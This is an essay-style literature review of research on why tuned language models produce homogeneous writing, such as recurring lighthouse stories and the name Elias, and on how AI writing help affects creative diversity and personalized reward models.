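Rivers and thieves are old metaphors for time, so models unsurprisingly learned them from human writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) studied a habit that human writing doesn't explain as easily. They asked four models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story, using five nearly identical prompts 1,000 times each.

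Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in published novels and in the public training data of OLMo, the only one of the four models that allows this. The figures are occurrences per million words:

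| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or pretraining text. At least one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories used for instruction tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for the final reinforcement learning. On this evidence, Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data as the likely source.

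This suggests, but falls well short of showing, that preference data caused the habit. In absolute numbers, the instruction-tuning data contained most of the stories with these words, 2,092 of about 3,000. For the preference data, the researchers counted only the answers the developer had marked as better. If the rejected answers contained just as many lighthouses, DPO would have had no training signal in their favor.

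Hamilton and Mimno accept that frequency can't explain the result, since these words appear in under 4% of the post-training stories but 88.3% of the generated ones. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves harmless stories about lighthouses. If so, models could have learned to write about lighthouses even if raters didn't like them.

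#### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Fortier and colleagues trace the sameness to pretraining, while Hamilton and Mimno find that pretraining text rarely contains the words in question. They may be describing different kinds of sameness. When a model is asked for a metaphor about time, it has a familiar association to draw on, and tuning makes it rely on that association more. The prompt "Write a story" suggests nothing in particular, so the model needs a default, and training can settle on one that few human authors use. The sandwich experiment shows that repeated examples can teach a model to write something it would otherwise hardly ever have written.

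Elias may also have been a likely name in the base model already. A name can be rare in a large body of text but likely after a particular opening, such as a cheerful assistant agreeing to write a story. Fortier and colleagues' preliminary analysis likewise found that frequency in pretraining text alone doesn't predict which metaphor will dominate. The obvious test would be to have OLMo's base model write 1,000 stories from the "Happy to help" opening and count how many include a lighthouse. Neither study did this, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other.

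### Same training steps, different data

The studies also disagree about which stage narrows the writing because the stage varies. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 along three training routes. Each version of the model gave 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories.

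In the "Think" route, the developer instruction-tuned the model on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. In the "Instruct" route, it trained that instruction-tuned model further on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both routes then used DPO and reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" route applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

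| Route | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models both ended with roughly a third of the base model's variety, but they lost the rest at different stages. Preference tuning had little effect on Think, perhaps because it had little variety left to lose. In the Instruct route, training on broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety the model had already lost, so instruction tuning can widen a model's writing as well as narrow it.

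On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories by the Vendi score, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. But a language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all the variety and won only about half of its comparisons, which makes sense because its training did not reward good stories.

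Some of the lost variety is just bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers by comparing only the correct ones. The loss that remained was 38% of the original on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. There is no comparable test for stories, so nobody knows how much of the drop from 6.9 to 2.6 would matter to readers.

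The study also provides evidence that maximizing a score can narrow output even when no one's taste is involved. On grade-school math problems, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct route removed 37% of the base model's variety. That stage used a program to check the answers, so it did not pool human preferences.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters could also narrow a model's output without disagreeing about anything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they give typical answers slightly more credit than they deserve. The researchers call this typicality bias and write it as

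reward of y = true quality of y + α ln q(y)

where q(y) is the base model's probability of producing y, which stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. The penalized optimum is proportional to q(y) × e^(reward/β). The bias adds a factor of e^(α ln q(y)/β), which is the same as q(y)^(α/β), so

p(y) is proportional to q(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

If the base model would produce two equally good story openings 60% and 40% of the time, tuning without the bias leaves that split unchanged. With the bias, at α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^6.7, or about 15 to 1. The first opening now appears 94% of the time, even though raters consider the two equally good apart from a slight preference for the familiar.

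Zhang and colleagues analyzed 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The researchers estimated this tendency at 0.57 when they used a Llama base model to measure typicality and 0.65 when they used a different base model.

Some of this preference for typical text may be a preference for better writing, since equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organization. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. If "per token" means the average, the weight on the total log probability of a 100-token opening is only 0.0057. The exponent is then 1.06, and the 60–40 split becomes about 61–39. The evidence that the bias exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes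 much of the narrowing.

Personalization wouldn't remove this bias, because a reward model trained on one person's choices would also learn that person's preference for familiar text. But it could help people with unusual tastes. Someone who prefers surprising text has a negative α, which lowers the exponent below 1 and shifts output toward text the base model rarely writes.

### Asking for a distribution

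Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no new training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. A tuned model favors the most typical response, so when asked for one joke it nearly always gives the same one. The most typical list of jokes with probabilities should look more like the range the model learned in pretraining.

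In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as an ordinary request did and improved human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety, and more capable models benefited more.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the loss of variety just by changing how a model is run. But they tested this narrowly, by switching off the Think model's step-by-step reasoning, which left the variety of its answers almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that changing the request in other ways can recover much of the lost variety.

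Asking the model for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, its coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Zhang and colleagues did find that verbalized sampling had an advantage over plain lists for poems, stories and jokes, which have no fixed set of answers.

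Either way, the method produces several options, which suits a diverse default but doesn't tell the model which one a particular person would like.

### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety during training, as Krea does for its image models. Li and colleagues describe two ways to do this for text. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs that favor rare but high-quality responses, and Chung and colleagues (2025) add a term to DPO for how much a response differs from others.

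Suppose a model writes eight good stories about lighthouses, one good story about a funeral and one incoherent story. The first method would favor the funeral story because it is both good and rare. But someone has to decide what counts as good, and the method would favor the incoherent story if that standard were too low, while only the lighthouse stories would pass if it were too high.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) instead trained a model to match how often people give each answer. The data came from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people the same question. When the show asked for something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers, so the model should give those answers 49% and 43% of the time.

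On new questions, the distance between the model's answers and people's fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Jo also reports that the model lost its creative abilities. The model had only a billion parameters, and its training examples were all very short answers, so a larger model with richer examples might keep more of its creative abilities.

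Slocum et al. and GX-Chen et al. propose methods that look more promising for creative work because they keep a quality score and change how training uses it. RL-Zero shows why the score matters, since its stories kept the base model's variety but were no better.

### How much comes from pooled preferences

Raters' judgments enter directly during preference tuning, so the direct effect of pooling them is at most roughly that stage's share of the narrowing. That share varies widely. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, DPO accounted for about 6% of the variety lost by the end of that stage in the Think route and 38% in the Instruct route. (The percentages in the table are rounded averages over 15 tasks.) In Li and colleagues' repeated continuations of the same opening, preference tuning accounted for nearly three-quarters of the loss.

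Pooling many people's judgments may explain only part of the narrowing that comes from preference tuning. Preference tuning also maximizes a score and can reward familiar text, and either could narrow the writing of a model trained on one person's judgments. Some of the comparisons in OLMo's Instruct route came from a GPT model rather than people, so the narrowing there is weak evidence about what happens when a developer merges many people's tastes.

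Pooled preferences could also affect a model before preference tuning. OLMo's instruction-tuning examples came largely from other companies' finished models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. If pooled preferences had already narrowed those models' writing, OLMo could have inherited the narrowing without any raters of its own. Some of the narrowing that appears to come from instruction tuning would then come indirectly from pooled preferences, and the ceiling on their effect would be too low.

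A developer could separate these causes by collecting many comparisons from each of several raters and training copies of one instruction-tuned model on them. One copy would learn from everyone's comparisons pooled together, and each of the others from a single rater's, with the same number of comparisons and the same penalty for every copy. If the single-rater copies differed widely from each other, pooling would have been hiding real differences in taste. If they all wrote stories about Elias and his lighthouse, personalizing the reward would do little to reduce that kind of sameness.

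## Experiments with people who write with AI

Models wrote the stories about Elias and his lighthouse on their own. People who write with AI can ignore a suggestion, rewrite it or borrow only an idea, so the sameness of a model's output doesn't have to carry over into their work. Researchers measure how much does by comparing people who write with AI help to people who write without it.

### Writing with a base model and a tuned one

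*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports the experiment that bears most directly on whether tuning is to blame. The researchers hired 38 native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting, who wrote 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn in school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When using a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

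The researchers had a language model summarize each essay as a list of about seven key points. They then compared the lists using Rouge-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between different essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
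| Similarity between the five suggestions | n/a | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays people wrote with InstructGPT were about 8% more alike than essays people wrote without AI. With GPT-3 the increase was about 3%, too small to distinguish from chance, although 100 essays per group might not be enough to detect a small effect. The share of distinct key points depends on how strictly "distinct" is defined, but essays written with InstructGPT had the lowest share under every definition the researchers tried.

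Writers relied on the two models about equally. With either one, they accepted a suggestion roughly 70% of the time, and the model supplied about a third of the final text. So the base model's more varied suggestions seem to have been no less usable, at least for continuing an essay that someone had already started.

The extra similarity came from the text that InstructGPT contributed. Writers' own key points were about equally similar with either model, and their own phrasing was as varied as when they worked alone. In these short sessions (about 15 minutes per essay), people apparently didn't begin to write like the model.

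This is good evidence that post-training causes narrowing, but it can't isolate the effect of pooled preferences. InstructGPT had gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, and in the comparisons of training stages, either step can account for most of the narrowing.

### The eight-sentence stories

The sameness came from text that the model wrote, so it might disappear if writers had to put everything in their own words. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested something close to this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, the best-known experiment on the subject. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet.

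The researchers randomly assigned 95 writers to work alone, 100 to a group that could request one story idea from GPT-4, and 98 to a group that could request up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers couldn't copy and paste it. Almost nine in ten of the writers who could request ideas asked for at least one.

Another 600 people then each read six stories and rated them from 1 to 9, without knowing that some writers had access to AI. The novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The "usefulness" score covered whether it suited its audience, could become a book and might interest a publisher.

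| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Enjoyment (points out of 9) | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (points out of 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The gains went mostly to less creative writers. Before writing, participants had taken the unrelated-words test that Wenger and Kenett gave to models. For the people who scored lowest, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and readers' enjoyment by up to 22.6%, which brought them level with the highest scorers. The highest scorers gained little or nothing from the ideas.

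The last row of the table uses embeddings. Doshi and Hauser took the cosine between each story's vector and the average vector of the other stories in its group, then multiplied it by 100. They describe the rise of 0.87 points as 10.7% of the range, because scores for people who wrote alone spanned 8.1 points. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, mistakenly describe this as a 10.7% rise in similarity. Their own table gives a starting score of 89.96, so the score rose by about 1%.

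The 1% figure understates the loss of variety, because the scores were already close to their maximum. As with the Spotify listeners, variance is roughly 1 minus the square of the score, so the variance among the stories fell by about 8%, from about 0.191 to 0.175. This measures variety between people, since each person wrote only one story.

The writers with access to five ideas gained more than those with access to one, and their stories were no more alike. This is mildly encouraging for systems that offer several options.

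### A social dilemma

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which a choice benefits each person who makes it but leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Writers who use AI ideas get better-rated stories, so no individual writer has a reason to stop, but if every writer uses them, the stories become more alike.

The evidence for the private benefit is fairly strong. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* combined 44 studies and found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone on creative tasks by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The gain was again larger for non-experts. However, the researchers found signs that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished.

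The harm to the group is less certain, because it depends on whether readers mind familiar plots. Each evaluator read only six stories, and someone reading their hundredth might be much less impressed by a plot they recognize. If readers tired of familiar plots, writers would have a reason to avoid them, which would partly resolve the dilemma.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond these stories. The participants weren't professional writers, earned nothing extra for a good story, and couldn't discuss their ideas with the model. Doshi and Hauser think the effect might be weaker in longer stories, where a three-sentence idea gives less guidance. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models wouldn't necessarily do better. Qiu and colleagues found that models' own answers mostly became more alike between 2024 and 2026.

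The experiment's most important limit is that everyone with the same topic got ideas from the same prompt. When Wan and Kalman ran the prompt about another planet 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a system gives many people nearly the same ideas, which other systems might not do.

### Rewarding originality

If writers respond to a reason to be different, paying them for originality should make their work more varied. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested this in two randomized experiments. In the first, 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words, and in the second, 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera.

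Half of the participants in each experiment could chat freely with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and half wrote alone. The researchers also told half of each group that the most original entries would earn a bonus, and told the other half that their bonus depended on meeting a quality rubric.

Most people with access to AI asked it for a complete draft at some point, 91% of them in the story experiment and 83% in the pitch experiment. The first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. By the embedding measures, these drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the texts people submitted. People removed much of this similarity by editing and asking for changes, but the final AI-assisted texts were still clearly more alike than the unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons.

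People who wrote pitches with AI produced more varied work on six of seven embedding measures when they were rewarded for originality. The reward was also associated with more varied work in the story experiment, but that difference could have been due to chance. In both experiments, AI-assisted writing remained less varied than the writing of people who worked alone, even with the reward.

People rewarded for originality still used the chatbot but kept less of its text. In the median pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% when the reward was for quality. Their pitches scored slightly lower on the quality rubric. The lower scores don't explain the extra variety, because among pitches with the same quality score, those from the originality group were still more varied.

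The bonus may not have caused the difference, because the two groups also had different instructions. The originality group was told to imagine a competition with thousands of entries and to stand out, while the quality group was told to imagine an assignment for a writing class. Telling people to be different might have worked as well as paying them. Either way, the result weakens the idea that AI help must make writing less varied by a fixed amount.

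People who had used AI more tended to keep more of its text, and Jo and Raghavan found no sign that these users had better strategies for being original.

### College admissions essays

Applicants to selective colleges have an unusually strong reason to stand out, so their essays are a good test outside the laboratory. Moon, Green and Kushlev analyzed 2,200 admissions essays, some by people and some by GPT-4, in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*. They measured the diversity growth rate, which is the number of new ideas each additional essay adds to a collection. If ten essays contain 30 different ideas and the eleventh adds two more, the growth rate at that point is 2.

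Each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the gap widened as the collection grew. Changing the prompts and settings didn't remove the gap. According to *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.’s Effects on Creativity*, an essay about this research, human writing offered up to eight times as many new ideas.

This measure captures an effect of scale that average similarity misses. Average similarity may be about the same among 100 essays as among 10,000, but if essays repeat each other slightly more often, the larger set can contain far fewer distinct ideas than it otherwise would. The comparison uses essays that GPT-4 wrote alone, so it probably overstates the effect when applicants edit the model's text.

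*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, a later study by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared personal statements submitted before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, by 372,793 applicants in all. The later statements used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, both within each essay and between essays. The trend was strongest among applicants from minority groups.

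Other things also changed over those years, so the comparison can't prove that AI was responsible. The researchers ran three controlled experiments, and AI use produced the same pattern. According to the newspaper To Vima, students uploaded essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to write new ones. Both versions had more varied words and less varied ideas, but the revised essays stayed more distinct from each other than the new ones.

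Findings about wording disagree somewhat. Jo and Raghavan cite *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) as evidence that admissions essays have converged in surface features of language since chatbots became common. The conflicting findings could both be true if each essay now uses a richer vocabulary but applicants draw on the same words.

These results make it less likely that the social dilemma will correct itself. Raters found the later essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together, mostly because the words were more varied. If admissions officers judge the same way, applicants will lose little by having the same ideas as everyone else.

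### Asking AI for ideas or for edits

The gap between revised and newly written essays suggests that AI's effect depends on what people use it for. In a preregistered experiment on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that metaphors became more alike across writers when AI supplied the ideas. When people used AI only to refine and explain their own metaphors, the collection was about as varied as one written without AI.

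People writing in a second language produced more varied metaphors than native speakers did. They kept this advantage when AI only refined their work.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar contrast from a randomized trial of essay writing. Essays by people who relied heavily on AI formed a small, separate cluster, while those by people who only asked for advice or used AI like a search engine stayed closer to the unassisted essays. This is weaker evidence than the metaphor experiment if people chose how heavily to rely on AI, because the heavy users may have had less to say to begin with. The plot of the clusters also uses t-SNE, which can make groups look more separate than they are.

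Personalizing an assistant to someone's phrasing may therefore leave most of the problem unsolved, because it could match each person's vocabulary and rhythm perfectly and still suggest the same plot to everyone.

### How large the effect is across studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who created with AI and people who created alone, to see how general the narrowing is. It finds a small increase in similarity across people who used AI, which doesn't seem to be due to publication bias. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation.

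If you pick one AI-assisted work and one unassisted work at random, an effect of this size means the AI-assisted work will be more like the others in its group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This assumes the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The difference is too small to reliably detect AI help in a single story. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, one GPT-4 idea had a somewhat larger effect than average, roughly half a standard deviation, judging from its standard errors.

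The increase in uniformity was largest when people proposed ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, and smaller for very open exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paper clip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). When a problem has fewer sensible solutions, people may be more inclined to accept the obvious ones that a model suggests.

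Some of the studies compared published essays or visual artworks from before and after AI tools became widespread, and these also showed a small loss of variety. But most of the 19 studies involved text, and hardly any involved music.

de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the narrowing persists after people stop using AI. In a few studies, participants who had worked with AI went on to do a new creative task, and their work was still more alike than that of other people. This would be more worrying than the main effect, because the sameness would then come from people's own thinking. But it rests on few studies, and Padmakumar and He saw no change in the sentences that people wrote themselves while using a model.

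Longer experiments give conflicting results. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a series of people or a series of AI models revised the same story, and the human versions covered a much wider range of themes. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) reports, by contrast, that human-only networks produced the least varied stories on average. Networks that mixed people and AI started out about as varied as the human ones, but grew more varied over successive rounds and ended with the most varied stories. Perhaps people and models each disrupt the other's usual patterns, in which case one-off experiments could make AI help look worse than it is.

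### Giving writers different assistants

In most of these experiments, everyone with AI help had the same model, but a few come closer to testing personalization.

Wan and Kalman changed the source of the ideas in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. They invented ten personas, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each one. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83 out of 100, compared with 91 for plots from the original prompt. Wan and Kalman then gave writers random plots from the persona set.

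The similarity score was 90.6 for stories by people writing alone, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five. With only 97 writers, these small differences could be chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the one-plot result and the original experiment's rise of 0.87 points. The original stories therefore probably became more alike because everyone was given similar ideas. The persona experiment measured only variety, so its plots may not have improved the stories as much as the original plots did.

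*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback from two models at once. The 247 participants each wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one. Some wrote alone, some got feedback from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some got feedback from both. The paired assistants had different roles, such as encouraging imagination or improving structure.

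The average similarity between ideas was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Two assistants therefore seemed to preserve the variety that one removed, although the difference between one and two fell just short of statistical significance. An AI judge rated essays written with one or two assistants higher than those written alone. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

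The extra variety among people with two assistants probably came from each person getting two kinds of advice, which is closer to a diverse default than to having many different models. It can't have come from different people using different models, because everyone with two assistants had the same pair. The people with one assistant were split between models from two companies, and their ideas still became more alike.

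*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* includes another partial test. It found tentative evidence that people writing in a second language produced somewhat more varied metaphors when they worked with the AI in their native language instead of English. Using a writer's native language is a simple form of personalization that wouldn't require a model of anyone's taste.

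A theoretical paper, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), examines what would happen if assistants also learned from the people who use them. It builds on models in which people repeatedly move toward an average and compares one shared assistant with a personal assistant for each author.

Suppose two authors start at 2 and 8 on a style scale, and each moves halfway toward their assistant's style in every round. If they share an assistant that copies their average, it stays at 5. The authors move to 3.5 and 6.5, then to 4.25 and 5.75, and eventually both write at 5. If each author instead has a personal assistant that also starts at 5 but moves halfway toward its own author, the first pair meets at 3.5 and the second at 6.5. The authors stay different, but they end up half as far apart as they were because both assistants started from the same default.

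No experiment appears to have tested whether stories vary more across writers when each writer uses a model fitted to their own taste. Such an experiment would need four groups: writers with no AI, writers who share one assistant, writers whose assistants have learned from their own earlier writing and choices, and writers whose assistants were fitted to another participant. If stories in the last two groups were equally varied, the variety would come from having different assistants, not from matching each person's taste, though people might still like the results of matching assistants better. Each participant would also have to write several stories to show whether one person's work becomes repetitive.

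## How much of taste is personal, and how well a model can learn it

An assistant fitted to one person's taste is useful only if that taste reliably differs from other people's and a model can learn it from a manageable number of choices. Psychologists have measured, mostly by using pictures, how much people's tastes differ. More recently, machine learning researchers have tried to predict individual tastes well enough to guide a generative model.

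### Shared and private taste

Suppose one person rates a painting 6 out of 7 and another rates it 3. Their tastes may differ, or the first person may have been in a good mood, or the second may have clicked carelessly. We can't tell which from one round of ratings. If both people rate the painting again a week later and give the same scores, the difference is probably taste. If they give 4 and 5, most of the original difference was noise.

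*Once more* (Honekopp, 2006) used repeated ratings to divide judgments of facial attractiveness into shared and private taste. Shared taste is everyone rating some faces higher than others, and private taste is one person consistently liking a face more or less than other people do. Across three experiments, the two mattered about equally.

Experts on attractiveness had believed that people's standards were largely shared. Honekopp blames a misreading of Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how reliable a group's average rating is. If n people's ratings correlate with each other at r on average, then

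alpha = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Alpha approaches 1 as the group grows, for any r above 0. With 47 raters and a correlation of only 0.2, alpha is 0.92. A developer who averages many ratings of each picture can likewise get a very stable score that describes few of the raters well.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the same method to abstract art. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, then do it all again a week later. This is how the variance divided up for the half of the group who rated by their own taste:

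| Source of variance | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people rating everything higher | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Private taste therefore made up 74% of all taste for abstract art and 36% for faces. The figures rise to 79% and 44% if a person's tendency to rate everything high or low also counts as taste. That tendency matters little for a generator, because adding a point to all of someone's ratings doesn't change which picture they like best.

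The researchers needed the second session to separate private taste from noise. Counting noise as private taste would have raised the figures to 81% for art and 50% for faces, making faces look much more divisive than they are.

The other half of the participants rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for art. For art, the instruction raised shared taste by two percentage points and noise by more than eight. Raters don't seem to know what art people in general like, so telling them to judge on everyone's behalf may not produce a good pooled score.

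#### Faces, landscapes and art

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared agreement across several kinds of pictures by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated the results from the public data. The second column below shows the squares of these recalculated values.

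| Pictures | Correlation with everyone else's average | Rough correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Landscapes | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Building interiors | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Building exteriors | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Art | 0.31 | 0.10 |

An average over many people keeps their shared taste and cancels out most of their private taste and noise. People therefore match the average better than they match each other, and squaring the first figure roughly estimates the second. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022), a review of the field, reports agreement of 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. These figures are close to those in the second column.

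Vessel and colleagues found that people were about equally consistent from one test to the next in every category, so careless answers don't explain the low agreement on art. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) reports the same pattern when people had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. The researchers suggest that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because those judgments have more consequences in daily life.

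That explanation works less well for sound. Bruder and colleagues had 62 people rate recordings of 22 trained singers, and expected the most agreement on lullabies and the least on opera. But listeners agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, and less on pop. Their tastes were highly individual in every style.

In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) analyzed ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces from the Australian Twin Registry. On average, identical twins' ratings correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. If sharing genes, and usually a childhood home, adds so little, a model that knows only someone's age, sex and nationality probably can't predict much of their private taste.

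Individual differences explained 69% of the variance in the twins' ratings of abstract images, 35% for scenes and 44% for faces. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, studies commonly find that individual differences explain at least half of the variance in aesthetic judgments. But these shares depend on which pictures the researchers choose. If every picture is about equally good, people share few preferences among them, so private taste explains a larger share of the variance. Leder and colleagues therefore chose some well-liked and some disliked pictures. By the same logic, as generators stop producing ugly or broken pictures, private taste should account for more of the remaining differences. None of these studies covers fiction, so they don't show how much readers' tastes differ.

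### How much a personal model could add

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the "room for personalization" as the gap between how well a pooled model predicts people's choices (the lower limit) and how consistent people are with themselves (the upper limit).

The ratings of art and faces allow a rough estimate of this room. If ratings follow bell curves and a score correlates with someone's ratings at r, the score picks the one they prefer out of two random pictures with probability

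1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A perfect pooled score captures all of the shared taste but no private taste. For abstract art, shared taste accounts for 15.9 of the 85 points of variance that affect a person's ranking, so the score's r is the square root of 15.9/85, or 0.43, and its predictions are correct 64% of the time. A perfect personal score also captures private taste, which raises r to 0.86 and accuracy to 83%. For faces, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 75% for the pooled score and 85% for the personal score.

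Personalization could therefore add as much as 19 percentage points for abstract art and 10 for faces. The rest of the errors come from noise, which no model could predict. Most pictures people ask for are neither abstract paintings nor portraits, so these figures are only a rough estimate of the possible gain.

### Reward models and the 25 raters

Current reward models seem to do worse when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of chatbots' answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely when the raters disagreed.

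This could have a statistical explanation. An answer can average 4.9 out of 5 only if nearly everyone likes it, so answers that divide people tend to average near the middle of the scale. Their averages therefore differ less from one another, which lowers the correlation with a reward model's scores. The average of 25 conflicting ratings is also less precise than the average of 25 similar ones.

Even perfect predictions of average taste would be wrong for people whose taste differs from it. A per-user reward model could predict their preferences too.

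### A score that depends on the person

Most per-user reward models have two parts. One turns any picture or text into a list of features and is the same for everyone. The other is a short list of numbers for each user. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, an October 2026 study of image generation, combine them in the simplest way:

score for user u = (weight of feature 1 for u × feature 1) + (weight of feature 2 for u × feature 2) + …

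The Bradley–Terry formula then turns these personal scores into predicted choices. All users' choices help train the shared features, so a new user's data only has to determine their weights.

Take two features, color and detail, and suppose that the average user gives each a weight of 1. A new user makes three choices:

| Chosen picture (color, detail) | Rejected picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|
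| 1, 2 | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, +1 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 1 | +1, +2 |

The first choice suggests that this person dislikes strong color. In the third, they accepted more color to get much more detail. Weights of −1 for color and 1 for detail would fit all three choices, but −10 and 10 would fit better, because larger weights widen the gaps between scores and make each choice look more certain. Without some limit, increasing the weights would always improve the fit.

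Developers therefore add a penalty for unusual weights, here for moving away from the average user. The fit maximizes

sum of ln(predicted chance of each actual choice) − γ × [(color weight − 1)² + (detail weight − 1)²]

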